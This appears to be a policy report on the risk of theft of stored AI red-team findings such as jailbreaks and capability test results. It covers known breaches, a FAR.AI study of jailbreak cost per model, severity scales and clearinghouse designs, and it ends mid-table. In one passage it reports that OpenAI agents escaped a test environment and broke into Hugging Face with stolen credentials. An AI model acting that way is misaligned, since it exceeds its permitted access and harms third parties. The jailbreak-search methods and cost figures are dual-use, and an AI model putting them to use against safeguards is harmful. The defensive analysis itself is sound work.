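Employees used the OpenAI forum to discuss the company's latest technology. The hacker took details of the technology's design but, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the breach is not thought to have exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. That makes a large loss of test records unlikely, though an employee could have mentioned a jailbreak or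 a test score in a post.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, about 15 months later.

#### Contractors

Journalists at Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepares training material for AI developers, managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential Google manuals. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. The exposure was at Scale AI, so better defences at Google or Meta would not have prevented it.

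Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects software to AI services. Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, and it published samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets.

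Mercor did not answer questions about the group's claims, so the extent of the loss is uncertain. Meta suspended work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A contractor that supplied examples for training models to refuse harmful requests could hold material useful for jailbreaks, but public reports don't establish whether Mercor had any.

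OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) also reports that Anthropic accidentally released source code the same month, and warns that the code could help future attackers.

#### Access to Mythos Preview

The Mercor breach seems to have led to unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations in Project Glasswing because of its hacking ability, but a handful of people in a private online group gained access on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, to guess where to find the model.

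Combined with a contractor's access, that information was enough to reach one of the most closely restricted models in the world, although it was neither a jailbreak nor a test result and Mercor might have considered it harmless. A store's owner therefore has to protect routine details, such as how it names and arranges its systems, as well as the findings.

The group reportedly used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. Nobody has reported that the group saw Anthropic's records of unfixed flaws. But people with access to a model this good at finding flaws can search for them without stealing a list.

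David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, reasonably thought a leak had been nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but that is a guess, since the group got in partly through a contractor's access that a foreign spy might not have.

#### A near miss and a disputed disclosure

METR, which holds several AI developers' secrets, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, someone systematically probed its systems and tried, but failed, to read internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) investigated with outside consultants, concluded that the attackers had seen no sensitive information, and increased its spending on security.

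The intruder may also be an AI model. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. It doesn't identify the information, so we can't count the case as a theft of jailbreaks or test results. The break-in still shows why anyone who tests powerful agents should keep the findings store out of the agents' reach.

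OpenAI brought in METR to investigate that break-in. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, but the researchers disputed its account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers' letter said that another, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

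OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so there is no basis for calling this a leak of jailbreaks or test results. The dispute does suggest that if staff don't know exactly what they may send to an outside tester, some will send too much and others will hold back information the tester needs.

#### No known theft of a dedicated store

None of these accounts describes the theft of a dedicated collection of jailbreaks or dangerous-capability results. This is only weak evidence that such collections are safe, partly because they are so new. The Forum's six members have shared information under their agreement for about 20 months, or roughly ten member-years in total. Even if each member had a 5% chance of leaking in any year, the chance of no leak so far would be about 60%.

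The owner of a store might also fail to notice a theft, as the CIA did for almost a year, or choose not to announce it, as Microsoft did in 2013. OpenAI's forum breach became public only because two people told a newspaper.

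## Judging whether leaked AI findings would do comparable harm

No theft of AI findings is known, so any estimate of the damage from one has to start from the software leaks. How reliable that comparison is depends on how jailbreaks differ from exploits and on what else a store of AI findings contains.

### How a fix reaches users

Most people use the leading AI models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls. The developer can block a jailbreak there for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Microsoft could do neither with Windows, and WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch released 59 days earlier.

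Anthropic did both in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and a US government order led the company to suspend access. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

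Even a 1% failure rate could matter if attackers could retry freely, because 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably smaller, because Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs, and someone who sends 100 suspicious requests is likely to attract attention. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a developer that had to block a whole stolen collection in a hurry might make its model much less useful for a while.

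A fix for one jailbreak is less certain to stop similar ones. A software patch usually removes a flaw by removing the faulty code. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that no set of examples covers every case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. They were responding to Google, which has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

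In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same expert-built jailbreaks against two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok. On questions about biological weapons, ten worked reliably against the older version and none against the newer one. In the other four areas tested, the number that worked reliably stayed about the same or rose. A developer can evidently block jailbreaks in one area without making the others any safer.

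Longpre, Klyman and colleagues point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. The Log4j flaws also affected many companies, but their products shared a faulty component, so one corrected version could serve them all. Separately built AI models share no such component, so each developer has to make its own fix, and the users of a developer that ignores a report of the jailbreak stay exposed.

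Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the developer can't fix or recall those copies. A leaked jailbreak adds little danger, though, because people can easily bypass the safeguards on such models anyway, according to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. A leaked test record might add more, by showing which available model gives the most help with a particular kind of harm.

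### Who could use a stolen jailbreak

A jailbreak can be text that the user only has to paste. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosive devices and attack plans. Such people probably couldn't write a worm around a stolen exploit, but they could use a stolen jailbreak, and a good collection would save them a lot of trial and error.

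Unlike WannaCry, a jailbreak does not spread by itself. It helps one person at a time, and that person still has to carry out the attack. This limits how quickly harm begins but may not limit how large it becomes, because a jailbroken model might help someone make something that does spread, such as a worm or a pathogen.

Misuse of a hosted model is also easier to trace. An exploit runs on the victim's machine, where the vendor may never see it, whereas a jailbreak runs on the developer's computers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If thieves stole a set of jailbreaks, the company could search those records for anyone who had used them, though it would miss any use more than 30 days old or on another company's model. Microsoft had no comparable way to find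 out who was using the bugs stolen from it in 2013.

### What it costs to find one afresh

How much harm a leak adds depends on what attackers could have found without it. For software flaws, a rough measure is the rate at which other people independently rediscover them. For jailbreaks, testers can search for new ones and use what they spend to estimate how much attackers would have to spend without the leak.

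In a July 2026 study for FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, Timm and colleagues built 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by randomly combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by judgement. The team tried them on four leading models with harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

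Running every candidate on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team screened them first. A candidate had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. The team ran those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that area, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, even if it worked in no other area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
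|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The figures for the two strongest models are lower limits based on the number of failures. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The true share is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker who searched at random would have to pay for many failed attempts.

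These prices are approximate. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for a Grok jailbreak in the cyber area. A stricter calculation in the full report gives $206, because it allows for near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. Both calculations assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes in a sample that people checked, so the two weaker models may have more jailbreaks than the table shows. These errors are small compared with the more than fifty-to-one gap between the two pairs of models.

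A model with a count of zero may still be unsafe. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which can be much more powerful. They also found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, yet CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards in between. By 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol itself to help with cyberattacks.

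The institute's work suggests measuring the security of the best models by how many hours experts need to break them. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes how the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although every system eventually failed. Few people are as skilled as the institute's specialists, and an ordinary criminal might not be able to break the same models in a year.

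A thief who steals a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 saves perhaps a few hundred dollars. A working jailbreak for Fable 5 would save more than $14,200, or replace expertise that the thief might be unable to buy. A leak therefore matters most for the best-defended models. A store may hold hundreds of entries for weakly defended models and only two or three for strongly defended ones, but those few are probably the most worth stealing.

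Attackers can also switch models. If they can get the same help from Grok for $58, a stolen Fable 5 jailbreak adds only what Fable 5 can do and Grok can't. Biology is an exception because the estimated cost was above $14,200 for all four models. An attacker would have no cheap alternative among them, so even a leaked Grok jailbreak could matter.

A store can be valuable even if it contains no finished jailbreaks. On Grok, about 6% of the random candidates worked, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Much of that difference came from knowing what tends to work, which a tester might well write down. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block exact copies of widely shared jailbreaks, but they expect the underlying ideas to keep working in new versions. A tester's notes could therefore stay useful long after the developer had blocked every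 example in them. However, the same expertise produced no working jailbreaks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can treat even one jailbreak as an emergency. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to CNAS, US officials soon heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, the first time it had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

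The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic called it narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. When Anthropic tested the claims, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

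Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check, and the government has not published evidence against it. The order ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, the commerce secretary said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

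Anthropic says the order affected a model available to hundreds of millions of people. If its account of the finding is right, the order did far more harm than the jailbreak could have done. An estimate of the harm from a leak should include the harm from such responses. If a whole collection were stolen, officials would face dozens of findings at once and might have to act before anyone had worked out which were serious.

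### A scale for severity

The dispute led Anthropic to draft a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
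- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill a person needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably have stayed at CJS-0.

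The discoverability score makes the scale useful for judging leaks. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows can score zero, while a public one gets the maximum score. A leak can therefore make an entry more severe even though the model and the jailbreak have not changed. The owner of a store could score each entry twice, once as a secret and once as public knowledge, to see which entries a leak would make much more severe.

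Severity also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of someone using a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. In December 2021, that would have been a serious jailbreak if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. Some entries in a store will become harmless in this way even if nobody fixes them. Others will become more dangerous, because a jailbreak may still work on the developer's next, more capable model. Earlier research found that jailbreaking made a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve.

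The scale is a draft, covers only cyberattacks, and doesn't specify who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but warn that developers have reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise models that withstand testing. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA, to run the assessments. One of CNAS's four criteria, missing from Anthropic's, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that the model carries out by itself. In June, a shared scale would have helped only if both sides had trusted whoever applied it.

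### What a capability result gives away

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes how the Forum's members set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test whether their models have reached them. The record of such a test may contain several things that carry very different risks: a one-line verdict, a score, the tasks, the method testers used to draw out the ability, and the model's harmful answers.

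*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out the most dangerous part of what is already public, which saves an attacker the search. Bostrom also lists harm from examples that people imitate, from vivid presentation, and from what people can infer about the sender from a message. For example, a developer that publishes most of its test results but withholds one may reveal that the result was alarming.

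| Content of the record | Main hazard if it leaks | After the developer fixes or withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, such as "above the threshold" | Attention | Largely lapses |
| Score | Attention, with a comparison between models | Largely lapses |
| Test tasks | Attention and ideas, or data if answers are attached | Remains |
| Method for drawing out the ability | Works like a jailbreak, or improves results from any model | Lapses for that model if the fix holds, but may remain for others |
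| Harmful output | Data | Remains |

A verdict or score mostly helps attackers choose a model. FAR.AI took that risk when it published a ranking that shows which models are cheapest to break. It withheld the details of the successful attacks and offers the full report only to approved readers, such as governments and developers. The ranking may help some attackers, but they could try four models themselves in an afternoon, and public embarrassment may push developers of the weaker models to improve. Secrecy also creates an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

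Test questions can be more harmful than they look because they show which steps experts consider important or difficult. The answer key may be even more dangerous. To grade the models, Timm and colleagues collected harmful answers from another model whose safeguards they had bypassed, then condensed the important information into a marking guide for each request. A file labelled as test material may therefore contain a summary of the harmful output.

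A developer can block a leaked jailbreak that works on one hosted model, but no single developer can block a technique that gets better work out of models in general. That technique will also keep working on every released copy of a model. Leaked harmful output stays dangerous whatever the developer does to the model.

Bostrom calls information that makes an adversary stronger an "enemy hazard" and observes that a country's own research can create it. EternalBlue is an example from software. A tester who gets a model to write weapon instructions, to prove that it can, also creates a document that somebody could steal.

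### Whether the knowledge helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers borrowed their views on publication too readily from software security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, while a patch usually takes weeks to make, removes the flaw completely and can spread through automatic updates. WannaCry suggests that patches spread more slowly than this implies, although a complete fix did exist.

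Many misuses of AI cannot be patched as software can, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good for security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

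Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research, but applying their tests to a findings store gives opposite results for different parts of it. A jailbreak of a hosted model resembles a flaw in a website, which the owner can repair in one place, so telling the developer about it helps defenders even more than an ordinary bug report does. Weapon instructions are at the other extreme. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses have no vaccine and that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A developer needs to know that its model gave such instructions, but the text itself is much more useful to an attacker than to anyone trying to protect the public.

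The same paper describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a disclosure because they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. The zone is narrow for a jailbreak of a weak model, since almost anyone who can use one could find one with little effort, but for a very well-defended model it includes novices and all but the best specialists.

### The case that the software leaks exaggerate the danger

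Suppose thieves take 500 working jailbreaks from a developer that notices at once. The developer still has its own copy, so it can test new safeguards against all 500 and protect every user within days or weeks. It can also search its logs for anyone who used the jailbreaks, or switch the model off if the danger is great. Many of the thieves' potential customers could get similar help from a weaker model for under $300. The jailbreaks don't spread by themselves, and no hospital is left exposed because it missed an update.

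By this argument, Mozilla's loss is a better guide than WannaCry. Few of the records Mozilla lost revealed severe, unfixed flaws, and only one led to a known attack. Most of a jailbreak store might do as little damage. But the argument depends heavily on the developer noticing the theft, and the CIA took almost a year to notice its own loss. It also assumes that blocking the 500 jailbreaks would stop the variants a thief could make from them.

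### The case that they understate it

A thief who stole EternalBlue had one way into computers, and one patch closed it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give a thief a source of new exploits that would still work after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak.

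The possible harm is also harder to reverse. Hospitals could rebook appointments after WannaCry, but the victims of a biological attack might not recover, and no software update could withdraw the leaked instructions. Boko Haram's reported interest suggests that some of the people who would use a leak are less restrained than an ordinary ransomware gang.

For most jailbreaks of hosted models, the argument that the precedents exaggerate the danger seems the stronger one, because attackers have easy alternatives and developers can fix the flaw quickly. The argument fails for a universal jailbreak of a highly capable, well-defended model until the developer learns of the theft, and it fails permanently for harmful output that is accurate and hard to find elsewhere. Nobody knows how much of the output in today's stores fits that description. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific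 and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work, and anyone who followed them would still need materials, equipment and practice.

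## Designing a store of AI findings

Most of the damage from a stolen store of AI findings would probably come from a few entries, such as universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models and accurate instructions for weapons. A designer can remove much of the danger by choosing carefully how to handle those entries. The first decision, though, is whether to gather findings from several developers in one place.

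### Separate stores, an index or one central store

Today each developer mostly stores its own findings. A thief would have to break into every company to get all their jailbreaks, and each company can fix its own models without asking anyone. But a jailbreak that works on several developers' models may stay unfixed at most of them because only one knows about it, and outsiders can't tell how long any fix took.

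A central index would list findings held elsewhere without describing the methods. An entry might give the date, the affected models, the type of harm, the severity, the state of the fix and a contact at the company that holds the details. Parts of such a system already exist in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws and in FLARE-AI.

Digital fingerprints like those in Anthropic's ledger are little help in matching jailbreaks, because changing one word produces a different fingerprint. Someone still has to read or test the findings to compare them. An index also works only if the holders of the findings answer requests, and a developer may be slow to help a competitor.

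A central store of full content avoids both problems. Its staff could test every jailbreak on every public model, grade them all by one standard and check whether the fixes work. But a single intruder could take everything, as the Shadow Brokers' source took complete tool kits from the NSA.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose is closest to a central store. It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a standard written with the developers' help, and outside specialists would check the harmful answers. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to fix the problem. It might also host shared datasets for training the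 classifiers that block jailbreaks.

After the embargo, researchers could publish their work under their own names and collect a bounty that developers fund. For each model, the clearinghouse would publish how often people had jailbroken it, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

The two writers base their argument on their own attempts to report jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation tests models for many leading developers, yet those companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. When the writers tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button that produced no acknowledgement and a legal form that came with no promise of action. Neither had a place to describe a method. A researcher who can't get a developer to act may sell the jailbreak, a danger that Anthropic has written about.

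An intermediary can also protect the researcher. In a message to a digital-rights mailing list, Ross (2023) said a bank might answer a researcher's report with a lawyer's letter, but wouldn't dare complain if the report came through the European Central Bank. Jailbreak researchers have a similar worry, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks the developers' usage rules.

Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks and says that fixes take long-term work. If it is right, many embargoes would end before the jailbreak was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, but a clearinghouse would still need a rule for jailbreaks that remain unfixed when the embargo ends. It could announce that the jailbreak exists and name the developer that has not fixed it, while keeping the wording private. That would put less pressure on the developer than full publication, but would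 give attackers much less help.

Developers may also prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A clearinghouse would create a dated record of this kind. EU law partly addresses this problem for software. Article 17 of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), provides that reporting a flaw does not by itself increase the reporter's liability. A similar rule might persuade AI developers to take part, though it shouldn't protect a company that received a report and ignored it.

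The proposal's greatest weakness is that it doesn't explain how the clearinghouse would protect its files, which, as described, could include full prompts, weapon instructions, training datasets and the identities of everyone who had submitted a report. Even the Dutch institute, a much more modest operation, lost thousands of email addresses. The risk of a leak is a strong objection to keeping all that material together, but a clearinghouse could still grade findings and coordinate fixes while storing far less.

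### The EU's platform for reporting software flaws

The European Union's central system for reporting security problems in software and devices, the Single Reporting Platform, went into use on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to use it. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they must report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, and flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited.

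A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The report goes to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws that nobody has exploited, and the platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so the platform should hold far fewer flaws than a vendor's own bug database. At least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw, but a thief could pass the details to many more.

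#### The open letter and the lawmakers' response

On 3 October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, 56 experts by EFF's count signed an open letter against the reporting rule. They warned in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unfixed flaws, "a tempting target for malicious actors". They added that even some of the world's best-protected organisations had lost such records.

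Alex Rice of HackerOne, where an employee had taken reports the year before, was one of the signatories. ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* quotes him as saying that sending such sensitive data to a handful of agencies gives attackers "a strong incentive" to break into them. The signatories wanted the rule dropped, or changed so that manufacturers would report only after a fix was public. They also wanted agencies banned from using the reports for spying or attacks.

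Lawmakers in effect replied by keeping the 24-hour rule but changing who would receive the reports first. They also extended the reporting duties, according to Inside Privacy's *The EU's Cyber Resilience Act Has Now Been Agreed*. Under the original plan, manufacturers would have reported directly to ENISA. The European Parliament supported this, but the member states wanted reports to go to national teams, according to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act co-legislators seek balance between roles of ENISA and CSIRTs*. The member states prevailed, and national teams gained the right to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

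The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency* described both changes in July, so they were not concessions to the October letter. But some politicians shared the signatories' fear. In The Record's *IoT vulnerability reporting obligations set to apply in EU from 2027*, Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, calls the flaws that ENISA would collect "a treasure."

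Sending reports to national teams first did little to make ENISA's store less of a target for attackers, since ENISA still gets most reports immediately. The national teams now have copies too. All 27 member states have named a team, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), so a report about a product sold in every member state would reach 28 organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about one in four.

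The signatories' claim that agencies couldn't use the reports to protect anyone is less convincing. *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025), a post by Austria's response team, CERT.at, describes how a team that receives a simple proof of concept may be able to turn it into a scan for vulnerable machines and warn their owners before there is a patch. Criminals could use the same scan for mass attacks, so CERT.at would share it under a label that restricts it to each recipient's organisation.

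#### Limiting and delaying the details

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when a national team may hold back all or part of a report. To delay a report because of its content, the team must conclude that sharing it would do more harm than good and that confidentiality labels would not reduce the risk enough. One of the first four reasons in this table must also apply. The other two reasons concern the security of a recipient or of the platform.

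| Reason for delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects a fix or guidance within 72 hours | When it arrives, or after 72 hours if it doesn't |
| The report contains enough to build an attack | When a fix or guidance is available |
| A partial report is enough for other teams to protect people | When a fix or guidance is available |
| The team is an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure | When delay is no longer necessary and the parties consent |
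| A recipient has had a breach or has poor security | When the recipient has dealt with the problem |
| The platform has had a breach | When ENISA confirms that the platform is secure again |

CERT.at had argued against delaying a report because a vendor promised a fix soon, since vendors had broken such promises "way too often". The Commission allowed the delay anyway, but a vendor that misses the 72-hour limit loses the delay. The same compromise is sensible for an AI store, where a developer might otherwise keep delaying a report by promising a new classifier soon.

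In particularly exceptional cases, a manufacturer can also limit what ENISA sees in the 72-hour notification. The national team keeps the full report, and until it releases that report, ENISA learns only that the report exists, roughly which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that the manufacturer has invoked security grounds. ENISA then holds something like an index entry, and an AI clearinghouse could make this arrangement its default.

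Users log in to the platform through personal accounts that require more than one proof of identity. National teams and selected manufacturers helped test the platform before its launch, and ENISA says it will retest it as necessary. The platform has been in use for less than three months, which is too short a time to tell whether the signatories were right about the danger.

### What to accept

A thief may later steal anything a store accepts. In Microsoft's 2012 leak, code meant to help partners test their products reached the public. CERT.at said of sharing exploit code, "often not needed, so why do it?" The same question applies equally to jailbreaks.

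A jailbreak record can have three parts. The index information, such as the affected model and the severity, can go to every participant. The wording of the jailbreak should go only to people who will test or block it. The model's harmful answers should almost never enter the store, because they stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. A researcher can use redacted answers to show that a problem is serious, as Barton-Cooper did for SpaceXAI. The developer can reproduce the full answers on its own systems if it needs to check.

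Other developers usually need only the verdict or score from a dangerous-capability test. The tester can keep the tasks, the answer key and the method used to draw out the capability private, or delete any of these that aren't needed to repeat the test.

Minimal entries omit details that some people need. Assessors have to see an attack to rate it, and engineers training a classifier may need hundreds of full examples. The store could accept an attack's full wording for assessment and set a date for deleting it, while developers send training examples directly to each other. Specialists could inspect harmful answers on the developer's systems, leaving no copy elsewhere. The specialists should choose the tests themselves, because otherwise the developer could show them only its model's mildest answers.

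Researchers' names and payment details should be kept in a separate system from their findings. An assessor doesn't need to know who found a jailbreak, and a thief who got both the findings and the names could pressure the researchers for more.

### Who may read what

The HackerOne employee who stole vulnerability reports needed only ordinary access, so a store should give staff access only to the entries they are working on. Otherwise one biology assessor could steal every cyber jailbreak, much as one CIA developer could access other people's tools.

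On the EU platform, a manufacturer can have one main representative and up to 20 others, and all 21 can read every report submitted for that company. This lets a colleague take over when someone is away and a 72-hour deadline is approaching. Most companies won't need to give that many people access, and they can appoint fewer. An AI developer could probably manage with two or three people on call, each able to open only the entries that affect the developer's models.

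It is harder to decide whether governments should receive the findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to hear of a jailbreak at the same time as the developers, so that officials don't have to rely on a company's account. EFF warned that governments could add reported software flaws to their "offensive arsenals", and they could do the same with jailbreaks. The Record noted that some national response teams, including Italy's, are part of intelligence services and may have a say in whether their governments keep flaws secret, while Germany's is independent of its security services.

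A clearinghouse could forbid offensive use in its terms, but outsiders would have no way to check that an intelligence agency complied. A safer policy would be to send governments the index entry and severity rating at once, and the jailbreak's wording only when an agency needs it for a specific defensive task. For example, an agency that suspects a developer of playing down a finding would need to run the jailbreak itself.

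The operator also needs the power to stop sending findings to a recipient that can't protect them. The EU rules allow this after a breach, or when a team relies on outdated software or is seriously short of resources. An AI clearinghouse would have to be willing to cut off a leading developer, which would be harder if that developer helped fund it. ENISA sought a contractor to build its platform with a budget of up to €11 million over four years, according to ComplexDiscovery. Developers could fund an AI clearinghouse on that scale, but their contributions should be fixed for several years so that none can withdraw funding after a decision it dislikes.

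### How long to keep an entry

Most of Mozilla's exposure came from a few old flaws, so how long a store keeps its entries can matter as much as how well it protects them.

As an illustration, if ten developers each hold 40 open findings and each has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 40 = 20 findings a year. A central store that also keeps a copy of all 400 and faces the same 5% risk adds 0.05 × 400 = 20 to the expected loss and makes it possible to lose all 400 in a single theft.

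If 400 findings arrive each year and the central store deletes each one after 60 days, it holds about 66 at any time (400 × 60/365). The added expected loss then falls to about 3 findings a year.

| Design | Expected loss per year | Most a thief could take at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer keeps its own | 20 findings | 40 findings |
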